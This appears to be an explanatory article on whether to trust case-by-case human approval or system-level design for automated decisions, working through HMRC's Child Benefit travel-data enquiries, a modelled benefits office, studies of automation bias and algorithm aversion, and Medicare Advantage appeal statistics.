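# System-level design versus case-by-case approval for automated decisions

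## Two ways to keep automated decisions right

An automated decision is a decision about a person, a payment or an action that software makes, or that software proposes and people usually accept. Benefit agencies use software to grant and suspend payments, insurers to answer requests for treatment, trading firms to place orders, and online platforms to take down posts. A growing number of companies also let AI agents carry out tasks on computers. The software may have learned from data, or it may follow fixed rules that an official wrote. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) covers both kinds. It is a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which checks how EU institutions handle personal data. The briefing does not go as far as calling recommendation software automated decision-making, but it advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on recommendations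 to treat the system as if it ran on its own.

Organisations can keep automated decisions right in two broad ways, case review and system-level design. Case review checks individual decisions, through either approval or appeal. In case-by-case approval, a person must accept each decision before it takes effect. In an appeal, an affected person asks for a second look at a decision the organisation has already made. System-level design means arranging rules, data, limits, feedback, incentives and responsibilities so that decisions come out right in general. Most organisations do some of each, but people disagree about which deserves the trust and the money when there are hundreds of thousands of decisions.

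### One decision from rule to effect

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays Child Benefit to around 6.9 million families. Claimants must generally live in the UK, but HMRC may hear nothing from a family between the claim for a newborn and the child's sixteenth birthday, so a parent who moves abroad can keep collecting the benefit for years. In August 2025 HMRC began a large search for such parents using Home Office travel records. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, describes what followed.

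The legal test is whether a claimant is ordinarily resident in the UK. Travel records don't show this directly, so the two departments checked instead whether the claimant had been out of the country for 12 weeks or longer. The data came mainly from passenger details that airlines send before departure, which include people who then miss or cancel the flight. The UK does not currently collect border-control data on people leaving. The match produced a list of names. After a few early checks, HMRC staff opened an enquiry on each remaining name, suspended the payments immediately and posted a letter asking for proof of residence. For people who had travelled to the European Economic Area, the letter ran to 14 pages, with more than 70 standard questions. If no answer came, HMRC ended the payments. Staff opened the enquiries, so the process was not fully automated, but the match largely determined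 whose payments stopped until they could prove their case.

A parent in Belfast might fly to Spain for a week, fly back to Dublin and drive north across the land border. The flight records would show a departure but no return. If the data match then shows a long absence, the payments stop, and the parent has to prove that she never moved away.

In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff checked the payroll tax system (PAYE) for signs that matched claimants still had a job in the UK. According to the National Audit Office, this check removed 12% of the matches before anyone lost a payment. It would probably have spared the Belfast parent if she had an employer. But experienced staff were not yet available for the full rollout, so temporary staff took their place. HMRC judged the check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the enquiry, after the suspension.

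Other checks happen only after someone complains. Claimants could ask the department for a Mandatory Reconsideration, a formal second look, or appeal, but their payments had stopped by then.

Sampling tests the process on a limited number of cases. For the pilot, HMRC sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants, opened 3,656 enquiries and found 61% of the claimants it investigated ineligible, against 50% in its other Child Benefit enquiries. The pilot succeeded as a test of the travel data, but it used a process that began with a payroll look-up, and HMRC then rolled out a process without that step.

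A check can also act on the design itself. When HMRC restarted in March 2026, it put a payroll check back at the front, added sea and rail crossings to the flight data, left out Northern Ireland claimants who had travelled to Ireland, and gave claimants a month to prove eligibility before suspending anything. (The parent who flew to Spain seems to fall outside that exclusion, so she would still depend on the payroll check or the month's notice.)

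Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, classify such checks by timing and purpose. They use "control" for measures that act before or during operation to prevent a failure. They use "oversight" for review after the event and supervision at the level of policy, and they include appeals among its remedies. They add that the boundary of a system is partly a management choice. A manager can describe a human inspector on an automated production line as an outside overseer or as one more component of the line. HMRC's payroll look-up can also be classed in two ways. It was case review in that staff did it one claimant at a time, but whether they did it at all was a question of design.

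### Isolated and shared errors

An isolated error has a cause specific to one case, such as a mistyped date of birth. A shared error comes from one fault in a rule, data source or procedure that makes many decisions wrong in the same way.

The Northern Ireland cases look like a shared error. HMRC's chief executive told the House of Commons Treasury Committee in a letter that by 27 July 2026 HMRC had closed around 23,700 cases from the first rollout and had confirmed approximately 14,400 of the claimants, about 61%, as eligible (Marks, 2026). In Northern Ireland it confirmed 744 out of 826, or 90%. An official reviewing one Belfast file would have seen a traveller with no return flight, and would have had to count other cases to learn that hundreds looked the same.

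Those 744 people make up only about 5% of the eligible claimants whom HMRC investigated, so the land border cannot explain most of these cases. The missing payroll look-up explains some of the rest. HMRC says the share of confirmed ineligible claimants was also low because it had begun to let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents. If that is right, a few of the 14,400 may not have qualified.

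A shared error can also be too small for any victim to notice. Ross Martin's *HMRC apologises for State Pension tax calculation error*, a note on a tax guidance site, reports that HMRC has used a wrong State Pension figure in its year-end tax calculations since 2010, and that the mistake may have affected as many as 3.1 million pensioners in 2024-25. The average overpayment that year was around £2 and the total about £2 million, according to Which?'s *Are you paying the right amount of tax on your state pension?*. Beyond the Vote (2026), in a summary of HMRC's letter to Parliament, adds that HMRC does not automatically repay overpayments below £9.99. Hardly anyone appeals over £2, and a clerk who compared a tax return with HMRC's own record would probably have found that they matched, because the wrong figure also went into the numbers that HMRC fills in on returns in advance.

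There is no sharp line between isolated and shared errors. When HMRC wrongly flagged a claimant who had cancelled a trip, the error was isolated in the sense that each cancellation had its own circumstances. But every such error depends on treating a passenger list as evidence of departure. How many errors count as shared depends partly on how far back someone traces their causes, and advocates of system-level design tend to trace them a long way.

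### Bad outcomes and bad decisions

The quality of a decision depends on what the decision-maker knew, or could reasonably have found out, at the time, so a bad outcome does not prove that the decision was bad. A lender that grants 1,000 loans, each with a 5% chance of default, should expect about 50 defaults, and all 1,000 decisions may have been sound. Equally, a lender that never checks a borrower's income may get its money back by luck.

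This matters for anyone who wants to measure errors, because judging decisions is harder than counting defaults. One answer is to consider both how an agency's decisions would probably fare before a reviewing tribunal and how the officials reasoned. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, recommends this in *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (2021).

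In the Child Benefit case, opening an enquiry into an eligible family could still be a reasonable decision. Investigators act on suspicion, and even in the pilot 39% of enquiries did not end in a finding of ineligibility. The stronger complaint about 2025 is that HMRC suspended payments before checking records it already held, which could have cleared many claimants. Once it ran a simplified payroll check that autumn, it restored some payments automatically. HMRC told the National Audit Office that it had done this for around 40% of eligible claimants by mid-November.

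### Where the dispute comes from

Manufacturers debated this choice before it arose for automated decisions. A factory can inspect every finished item and throw out the bad ones, or it can use process control, which means using samples to track the error rate of the whole process and acting when that rate changes. The statistician W. Edwards Deming urged firms to stop depending on inspection for quality.

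The same question arose in public administration through the courts. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it ends their benefits. It reasoned that an agency decides more accurately when the person affected can answer the case against them, much as in court. But benefit programmes decide enormous numbers of claims, and many claimants lack the means to pursue a hearing. ACUS's *Quality Assurance Systems in the Adjudication of Claims of Entitlement to Benefits* (1973) proposed what it called "positive caseload management", in which an agency would set standards for accuracy, timeliness and fairness, continuously measure its decisions against them, and use the results to find what needs improvement. In the supporting report, the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw suggested that one might view this as the management side of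 due process, so he was offering it as a legal protection as well as a way to run an office.

Scholars have since applied the argument to software. Evelyn Douek has argued for a system-level approach to content moderation on social platforms, and Ben Green has questioned laws that rely on a human overseer to make government algorithms safe.

### The case for each side

The first argument for individual review is about justice. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, examines individual justice, the idea that each case needs assessment on its own merits, without generalisation from earlier ones, and argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve it. Even an excellent rule sorts people into groups and will treat some of them according to their group. A reviewer can also learn facts that the records lack. The Belfast parent knows that she came home by road, which no flight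 list shows, and a short telephone call can bring that out. Critics of approval tend to overlook that it can protect a person from an error whose cause nobody has yet found, whereas designers can only guard against what they have thought of. However, Binns notes that when an organisation applies human judgment unevenly, some people get individual justice and others do not, which is itself inequitable.

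The argument for system-level design is that caseloads are large and many errors share a cause. ACUS considers reviewing every case impractical for agencies with heavy caseloads. It also warns them against judging quality by appeals alone, because appealed cases may not be representative. Fixing a faulty rule protects everyone it affects, including people who would never have complained. Adding a reviewer to a faulty process leaves the fault in place and may delay its repair because, as the EDPS points out, managers who expect staff to catch errors have less reason to test the system. The EDPS concludes that human oversight should complement sound design rather than compensate for its absence.

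The Child Benefit case supports both approaches. Many claimants lost money because a case-by-case check was missing, and the problem came to light as more individual claimants called. But the check was missing because HMRC had moved it, a process decision made at an operational level without a formal risk assessment. More care over individual files would not have reversed that decision.

### The benefits office

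Real organisations seldom know their true error rate, which makes methods hard to compare. An imaginary benefits office with invented figures makes the comparison easier. The office makes 100,000 automated decisions a year, and 4,000 of them (4%) are wrong, meaning that they differ from what the law grants given the claimant's true circumstances. Of these, 2,000 are wrongful refusals and 2,000 are wrongful awards.

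A proper check of one decision takes 10 minutes, so checking all 100,000 would take about 16,700 hours, or roughly ten full-time reviewers. Ten salaries is a significant but not unreasonable expense, so cost alone does not rule out checking every decision at this scale. (A yearly check of the same length on all 6.9 million Child Benefit families would need about 690 reviewers.) The reviewers would spend 96% of their time on decisions that were already right. Even if they never missed an error, they would need 25 checks on average to find one, which would take a little over four hours.

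Suppose one faulty rule causes 1,000 of the 4,000 errors. Ten perfect reviewers would correct the same mistake 1,000 times in a year, and do so again the next year unless one of them told whoever maintains the rule.

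## Approving decisions before they take effect

Approval can increase the number of errors at the benefits office. Ten perfect reviewers could remove every error, but real reviewers miss some wrong decisions and change some that were right.

### From queue to record

In an approval process, the software proposes a decision and the case waits in a queue until a person releases it. The organisation decides which cases wait and how many people work through them, and this determines how much time each case gets. Halving the staff halves that time. Waiting also harms people when the decision is about a payment they need.

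The reviewer then opens the case and sees what the screen's designers chose to show, usually the proposed decision and some of the facts behind it, and sometimes a confidence score or an explanation. If these are the facts the software used, as with the Belfast parent's flight records, the reviewer can check whether the decision follows from them but not whether they are true or complete.

Reviewers often see the system's proposed answer before they start to judge the case themselves. The EDPS suggests that auditors examine whether reviewers do better when they commit to their own view before seeing the system's answer.

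A reviewer who disagrees with a decision needs both the means and the permission to change it. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups with different levels of support. The rules allowed advisers to override the result, but according to the EDPS, they had too much work and too little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

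The last step is to keep a record of how each decision was made. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a medical review, recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI result and the final decision, and counting changes from right to wrong as well as corrections. In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, junior physicians classified deposits in the neck arteries from written reports, with and without help from a language model. With help, their most common error fell from 88 cases to 21, but in 33 of 800 readings (4.1%) they had been right on their own and were wrong with the AI. The help looks well worth having, but a record of only the final answers would have hidden those 33 cases.

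### The error rate after review

Let e be the share of decisions that are wrong before review. The detection rate, d, is the share of wrong decisions that a reviewer catches and corrects. The false override rate, f, is the share of right decisions that a reviewer wrongly changes. Reviewers miss a share 1 − d of the wrong decisions, which leaves e(1 − d). They also spoil a share f of the right ones, which adds (1 − e)f. The error rate after review is therefore:

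e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Suppose the reviewers in the benefits office have a detection rate of 50% and a false override rate of 3%. They correct 2,000 of the 4,000 wrong decisions but wrongly override 2,880 of the 96,000 right ones. The office ends the year with 4,880 errors, and its error rate rises from 4% to 4.88%.

Review reduces errors only if ed is greater than (1 − e)f. With e at 4% and d at 50%, f must stay below about 2.1%. In other words, more than half of all overrides must be right. In the benefits office, 2,000 of the reviewers' 4,880 overrides (41%) are right.

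Right decisions outnumber wrong ones by 24 to 1, so a small change in f matters far more than a small change in d. Raising detection by one percentage point removes 40 errors, while raising false overrides by one point creates 960. This is a problem for managers who want more vigilant reviewers, because suspicious reviewers tend to question right decisions too. If a campaign raised detection from 50% to 70% but also raised false overrides from 3% to 4%, the office would end up with 5,040 errors.

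The same reviewers can also start adding more errors than they remove as the software improves. If d is 50% and f is 3%, review reduces errors only when the software is wrong more than about 5.7% of the time. It would lower an error rate of 10% to 7.7% but raise an error rate of 1% to about 3.5%.

We can learn little about either rate from how often reviewers agree with the software. In the benefits office, a perfect reviewer would agree with it 96% of the time, and the harmful reviewers described above would agree about 95% of the time. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. The officers may have been rubber-stamping, but we can't tell from that figure alone. To measure either rate, someone has to establish independently which decisions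 were right.

The formula treats all errors as equally bad, and they often aren't. If a missed error deprives a claimant of months of income while a false override causes a week's delay, the office might reasonably accept 2,880 false overrides to prevent 2,000 missed errors. Before counting salaries, this would be worthwhile if the average corrected error did more than 1.44 times the harm of the average false override. The formula also treats d and f as fixed, but they depend on the cases, the screen and the reviewer's working conditions that day.

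### Why detection falls

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without weighing other evidence. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The review cites a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of the bias's size. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures for very experienced radiologists were 82.3% and 45.5%.

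In the formula's terms, detection ranged from about 20% to 45%, and readers also departed from about one in five correct suggestions. With 30% of the later suggestions wrong, inexperienced readers would have raised the error rate to about 38%, while very experienced readers would have left it roughly unchanged. Because the suggestions were simulated, the study's age matters less than it would for a test of a real 2023 system. But an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than most organisations would tolerate in use.

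A more recent trial used a much higher error rate. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians to classify heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. They told the physicians that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but they set it to be right 90% of the time in the first block of ten recordings, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and never in the fourth. In the last block, they also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, as an extra sign that the system was malfunctioning.

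In the first block, the physicians were right 81.45% of the time, less often than the AI they were supervising. To score that low, they must have rejected at least 9% of its correct answers, even if they caught none of its errors. In the second and third blocks, they did better than the AI but worse than physicians working without it.

In the fourth block every AI answer was wrong, so the physicians' accuracy, 58.33%, is also the share of AI errors they caught. With only two possible answers, random guessing would have caught 50%. Half of the physicians classified each recording once before they saw the AI's answer, and the accuracy of those first answers did not decline over the four blocks. They could still hear the difference, but they gave up correct answers after seeing the AI's wrong ones.

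That half of the group tested the idea of forming a view first. In the last block it detected 52.08% of the errors, against 64.58% for the physicians who saw the AI's answer at the start. With 24 people in each group and large differences between individuals, this is weak evidence that committing to a view first does harm, but better evidence against relying on it as a cure. Physicians' confidence in their own first answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI, and Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led them to doubt themselves before the AI.

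Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes. This is perhaps the most worrying result for anyone who relies on reviewers to notice and report failures. But 18 of the participants were final-year students, they heard the same ten cases in each block, and the task left out everything else a physician knows about a patient. The AI's reliability also fell more suddenly than it would in most real failures. The researchers recruited participants between October 2023 and May 2024, but the results don't depend on how good AI was then because the researchers set the AI's error rate themselves.

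Reviewers also miss errors because their attention drifts when errors are rare. At the benefits office, a reviewer who detects half of the errors corrects only about one wrong decision a day. The EDPS points to a remedy from airport security, where software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, proposes a similar method for approval, with known errors placed among real cases to measure the share that reviewers catch. With 200 planted errors, an office could estimate its detection rate to within about seven percentage points. The false override rate is harder to estimate. To distinguish a rate of 3% from the break-even rate of 2.1%, the office would have to re-examine well over a thousand reviewed decisions. Planted errors also resemble errors that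 somebody has already thought of, so the measured detection rate may not apply to unexpected ones.

High volume makes this worse because reviewers tire and have less time for each case, especially where managers set quotas. The EDPS notes that content moderators often have only seconds to assess what an automated system has flagged.

A reviewer may also have no evidence except what the system supplies. The system selects the relevant facts and draws intermediate conclusions before a person sees anything. Explanations can help a reviewer follow that reasoning, but they can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. In a 2021 experiment that the EDPS describes, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients. They chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with an easily understood explanation.

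Reviewers can struggle to learn from experience that an algorithm's advice is wrong. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians treated fictitious patients whom an AI had wrongly labelled as more or less sensitive to a medicine. They saw the result of each treatment, which was enough to show that the labels meant nothing, but they struggled to learn this. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine (*AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*) found in their own experiment that people do not learn to disregard poor recommendations, but they also cite child welfare experts who did correct an algorithm's erroneous advice.

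### Reviewers who reject good advice

Automation bias lowers d. Reviewers can also distrust software that is right, which researchers call algorithm aversion, and this raises f.

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, studied whether a human overseer stops an AI from discriminating. They asked 528 people in Italy and Germany to do timed sums and to play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. They then trained two kinds of model to predict who would do well. The "generic" model used gender and nationality among its inputs and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The "fair" model left out gender and nationality.

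In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose one applicant to hire or lend to from each of 12 pairs of these applicants. About a third decided alone, a third had advice from the fair model, and a third had advice from the generic one. The researchers told participants which kind of model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

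Participants were equally likely to follow either model. Those who decided alone had slightly favoured women. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the generic model it became a preference for men. Italian applicants also lost out under the generic model. So the overseers did not filter out the discrimination, even after a warning. Yet when the model's overall grade favoured one applicant by two steps, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice, and Gaudeul and colleagues describe this behaviour as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

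The results are hard to interpret morally because the researchers paid participants according to how well a chosen applicant had performed. The generic model predicted performance better than the fair one (about 91% accuracy against 85%), so someone who cared only about pay had a reason to prefer the discriminatory advice. Real employers create similar pressures, though. In follow-up interviews, participants saw their role as representing their employer and did not say they were willing to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override and for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Centre's own summary, concludes that organisations should move from relying on individual overseers to an integrated system that addresses the biases of both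 people and software.

### What the experiments say together

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) combined 1,955 measured effects from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by a Hedges' g of 0.53, a medium-sized gain. Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse by 0.35 than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

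People can therefore cite this work for opposite conclusions. Someone who adds software to a manual process compares the combination with people alone and sees a gain. Someone who adds a reviewer to an automated process should compare the combination with the software alone, and if the software is better than the reviewer, the average result suggests a loss.

An earlier meta-analysis by the same researchers, published in 2024 and covering mostly older kinds of AI, split the results by relative skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the combination beat both the human alone and the AI alone by 0.46 when the human was better than the AI, and fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that the losses came in decision tasks, while content creation tasks showed gains, and that the overall loss vanished when the researchers looked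 only at studies from 2022 and 2023. The 2026 analysis, which draws on almost entirely different studies, found the loss again.

There are several reasons to treat the average with caution. Only 171 of the 1,955 effects included a test of the AI alone, and the results varied greatly between experiments. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage. Many of the tasks were also very different from approving a benefit claim. Still, the average is consistent with the first block of the heart-sound trial, where a fairly accurate system became less accurate under supervision.

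Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results where people and AI divided the work, for instance by handling different sub-tasks, and bigger gains over unaided people where the AI gave explanations. The second finding seems to conflict with the antidepressant experiment. Explanations may help on average but do harm when the AI is wrong, and an average gain would not reveal that harm. Both findings are exploratory, since the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

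### Degrees of human involvement

The term "human in the loop" covers very different arrangements. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies them using oracle machines, which are abstract computers that can pause, put a question to an outside source and continue with the answer. In the paper's model, the outside source is a person, and a question counts as real only if different answers lead to different sets of possible results.

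In trivial monitoring, the person can stop the machine or let it finish, but cannot change what it computes. (Mathematically, the machine computes a total function that doesn't depend on the person.) In endpoint action, the machine sends the person one question at the end and outputs the answer, which corresponds to a many-one reduction. In involved interaction, it sends more than one question, possibly an unlimited number, and computes in between, which corresponds to a Turing reduction.

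Their example is a route planner, which might offer a driver one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or work with the driver from the start on where to go, when to travel and how often to stop. At the benefits office, trivial monitoring would mean a screen with an amount and two buttons. With endpoint action, the reviewer could pick or enter a different amount. With involved interaction, the software might prompt the reviewer along the way to say whether two people on a claim share a household, or whether an income record is out of date.

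Plain accept-or-reject approval is therefore trivial monitoring, and so is a coding agent's request for permission to run a command. Despite the name, Chiodo and colleagues accept that the power to stop a process can be a crucial safeguard. But stopping a decision doesn't correct it. If a reviewer blocks a wrongful refusal, the claimant still has no money until someone makes a new decision. The formula for errors after review assumes that the reviewer can both stop and correct decisions.

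Chiodo and colleagues use a fatal 2018 crash in Arizona to show how such an arrangement fails. An Uber test car was driving itself, with an employee at the wheel to take over if necessary. The system detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but its designers had not programmed it to recognise someone crossing the road away from a pedestrian crossing, and it misclassified her for the next 4.1 seconds. It warned the driver 0.2 seconds before impact, which is about as long as a person takes to react. The driver had been looking down, allegedly at her phone, after 19 minutes in which the car had not prompted her to do anything. Chiodo and colleagues group failures into five categories: the machine, the workflow, the interface, the human and outside circumstances. They find all five in this case, so the driver's inattention was only part of the failure. They count the law's failure to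 hold the company to account among the outside circumstances.

They recommend more than trivial monitoring where possible, arguing that each real question reveals something about what the machine is doing and lets people apply their judgement earlier. But after twenty exchanges between a person and a machine, it may be impossible to say whose contribution caused a bad result, whereas it is obvious who is responsible for a single approval at the end. Their argument is mostly theoretical and includes no measured error rates. The finding that dividing the work is associated with better results supports it only indirectly, because a divided task can still end in a single approval.

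### Reviewing only some cases

If reviewers do harm where the software is nearly always right, an organisation can send them only the cases where it often goes wrong. A check is worth making when the expected harm it prevents exceeds its cost plus the expected harm of false overrides. For a case with probability p of being wrong, this means:

pdH > c + (1 − p)fK

Here H is the harm of an uncorrected error, K is the harm of a false override, and c is the cost of the check. If H and K are equal and checks are free, the condition reduces to the earlier 5.7% threshold, applied to a single case instead of the whole caseload.

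Suppose the benefits office can rank its decisions by risk, and that the riskiest 10% contain half the errors, or 2,000 wrong decisions out of 10,000. If the same reviewers as before check only this group, they miss 1,000 of the errors and change 240 right decisions to wrong ones. Another 2,000 errors remain in the 90,000 decisions they don't review. The total is 3,240 errors for about 1,670 hours of work, against 4,880 errors and 16,700 hours when the office reviews everything. Reviewing the other 90,000 decisions therefore takes about 15,000 more hours and adds 1,640 errors, because only 2.2% of those decisions are wrong, well below the threshold.

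Compared with no review, the office removes 760 errors, at a little over two hours of work per error. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how an error affects the claimant, but two hours of an official's time seems justified to prevent a benefit from being wrongly refused.

This kind of review depends on how well the queue is ranked, and one way to rank it is by the software's own confidence. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes an experiment in which people made decisions with several AIs that were all right 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The researchers scored this separation on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Each extra 0.1 was associated with about two percentage points more accuracy for the human and AI together, relative to the better of the two alone. The experiment tested advice rather than queue sorting,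 but sorting by confidence also depends on that separation.

Cases can also be selected for human review using signals other than the software's own confidence estimate. The EDPS gives the example of a welfare system that alerts an official when income records conflict with what a claimant declared, or when there are signs of undocumented hardship. It warns against assuming that a system will refer difficult cases to a person unless it is built to, since even one that registers high uncertainty may have no way to do so. Ambiguous credit cases could also be selected for review. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, considers human judgement indispensable in credit decisions, particularly in such cases.

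Selective review misses errors in decisions the system is confident about. These are likely to include the 1,000 errors from the benefits office's faulty rule, because the software applies that rule to complete, consistent records and nothing marks the cases as risky. If all 1,000 fall among the 90,000 unreviewed decisions, even perfect reviewers would leave 2,000 errors. The office would also get a misleading picture of its decisions, because review would cover only the cases the software already found difficult. Checking a random sample of the other 90,000 would reveal some of the missed errors.

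Selective review works best on isolated errors that show up in the data, such as a mistyped income that contradicts a tax record. It can be less effective than full review at catching errors shared by many decisions, because a reviewer who sees every decision may notice the same odd refusal recurring.

### When approval works

Approval is most likely to work when cases are few and stakes are high. Reviewers then have time for each case, and the stakes can justify a thorough check. High stakes can also justify a fairly high rate of false overrides if the decision is hard to reverse and a mistaken override causes only delay. A hospital considering an irreversible operation meets these conditions, unlike an office adjusting 100,000 payments by a few pounds each.

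Approval also needs evidence that doesn't come from the system under review. At HMRC the payroll look-up worked because an employer's records are separate from a passenger list. Independent evidence isn't enough by itself, since the physicians in the heart-sound trial could replay every recording and still deferred to the AI. It may also help to keep the human and AI judgements separate. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that combining independent human and AI judgements gives more accurate decisions than letting people see the AI's advice. Forming an independent view first did not help in the heart-sound trial, but the physicians there could revise that view after seeing the AI's answer, and many did.

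A second reviewer can also add independence, an approach the EDPS discusses as the four-eyes principle. Suppose the benefits office lets an override stand only if a second person, who doesn't know what the first decided, reaches the same conclusion. If the two make their mistakes independently, detection falls from 50% to 25%, but false overrides fall from 3% to 0.09%.

| Arrangement at the benefits office | Errors left | Hours of review |
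|---|---|---|
| No review | 4,000 | 0 |
| One reviewer, every case | 4,880 | 16,700 |
| One reviewer, riskiest 10% | 3,240 | 1,670 |
| Every case, second reviewer must confirm overrides | 3,090 | 17,500 |
| Riskiest 10%, second reviewer must confirm overrides | 3,510 | 1,870 |

When the office checks every decision, requiring a second reviewer to agree with each override turns a harmful process into a useful one, because most of the first reviewer's overrides were mistakes. In the riskiest tenth of decisions, most overrides were right, and the requirement blocks more good changes than bad ones. In reality, two reviewers who read the same file will often make the same mistake, so the gain from checking everything twice would be smaller.

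In *AI-interpreted echocardiograms comparable to human reports, may halve reading time*, Buzby (2026) describes a trial in which cardiologists checked draft reports on ultrasound scans of the heart. Drafts by AI were noninferior to drafts by people, meaning that they were not worse by more than a set margin, and they may cut reading time substantially. The cardiologists could not tell which drafts the AI had written. The trial suggests that expert approval can fit into a fast process when the drafts are good, but it doesn't show how many errors the cardiologists would catch if the AI began to fail.

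The remaining conditions concern the reviewer's position. The EDPS adopts four from a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues. Reviewers must have a means to intervene in the system and override it, the information they need to understand and evaluate a decision, the agency to overrule it when appropriate, and intentions that fit the role. The EDPS adds practical requirements such as enough time, relevant expertise and training that includes examples of the system failing. An organisation can write the means to intervene and the information reviewers need into a specification. Agency is harder to secure, because a reviewer who wrongly overrides the software has made a visible personal mistake, while one who accepts a wrong answer can blame the software. Managers who want overrides therefore have to make it safe for reviewers to get some of them wrong, while still tracking how many are wrong.

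## Correcting decisions after a complaint

People who appeal have more reason to look closely at a decision than reviewers in an approval queue, who spend most of the day on decisions that were right. A parent whose Child Benefit has been stopped by mistake, for example, knows the relevant facts, such as where she lives, and wants the mistake fixed. But by the time someone appeals, the decision has already taken effect, and the organisation hears only from people who complain.

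### From notice to repair

For an appeal to correct an error, the person affected must learn of the decision, understand it well enough to suspect a mistake, complain before the deadline, get a hearing from someone with the power to change the outcome, and win. This corrects only one case, so if the error came from a faulty rule, someone must also report the result to whoever maintains the rule and get it changed.

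Some people drop out at every step. Suppose that of the 2,000 people the benefits office wrongly refuses, 80% find out in time, half of those realise that something may be wrong, and a quarter of those appeal. That makes 200 appeals, or 10% of the wrongful refusals. If 80% of them succeed, the office corrects 160 decisions, which is 8% of the wrongful refusals but only 4% of all errors. The other 2,000 errors are wrongful awards, and hardly anyone appeals against money they have received.

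A perfect tribunal would add only 40 corrections. Doubling the share of people who complain would add 160, assuming the additional complainants won as often as the current ones. An office that wants appeals to catch more errors should therefore probably fund clearer letters and help with forms before it funds better hearings.

The last step matters most when errors share a cause, like the 1,000 from the benefits office's faulty rule. If these are all wrongful refusals, and the people affected appeal and win at the same rates as everyone else, 80 of the 160 successful appeals concern that rule. An official who read those 80 files together could reopen the other 920 cases and have the rule changed, preventing another 1,000 errors the following year.

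### What the success rate leaves out

Real appeal rates can be close to the invented ones. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that provide Medicare, the US public health insurance mainly for older people. They often require prior authorisation, meaning the insurer must approve a treatment before covering it. Some insurers use AI to review the requests, though the published figures don't separate those decisions from the rest. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), which analyses data that insurers must report to the government, insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7%. Only 11.5% of the denials led to an appeal, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of those. Appeals therefore changed about 9% of the denials, or 380,000.

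Patients and doctors choose which denials to appeal, so it doesn't follow that about 80% of all denials were wrong. The denials they accept may be largely correct if they mostly appeal strong cases, but may be wrong just as often as appealed ones if people give up because they are ill or don't understand the letter.

Let a be the share of denials that people appeal, w the share of appeals that succeed, and u the share of unappealed denials that are wrong. If successful appeals identify wrong denials correctly, the error rate among all denials is:

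aw + (1 − a)u

Appeal statistics show how many denials were appealed and overturned, but not how many of the unappealed denials were wrong. In 2024, 9.3% of denials were overturned on appeal and 88.5% were never appealed. The overall error rate would be about 14% if 5% of the unappealed denials were wrong, and about 80% if 80% of them were. Even the 9.3% is an uncertain measure of error. KFF points out that a doctor's original request may have lacked documents that arrived with the appeal, in which case the insurer may have made a reasonable decision on what it had.

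Comparing organisations doesn't solve the problem, because a low appeal rate doesn't consistently go with a high success rate. In traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, people appealed 1.5% of denials for medical equipment in 2022 and won 63.9% of the time. For non-emergency ambulance transport, they appealed 19.6% of denials and won 26.3% of the time. But among the Medicare Advantage insurers, Kaiser had both the smallest share of denials appealed (1.6%) and the lowest success rate (51%). Nobody can work out u from figures like these without re-examining a random sample of the denials that people accepted.

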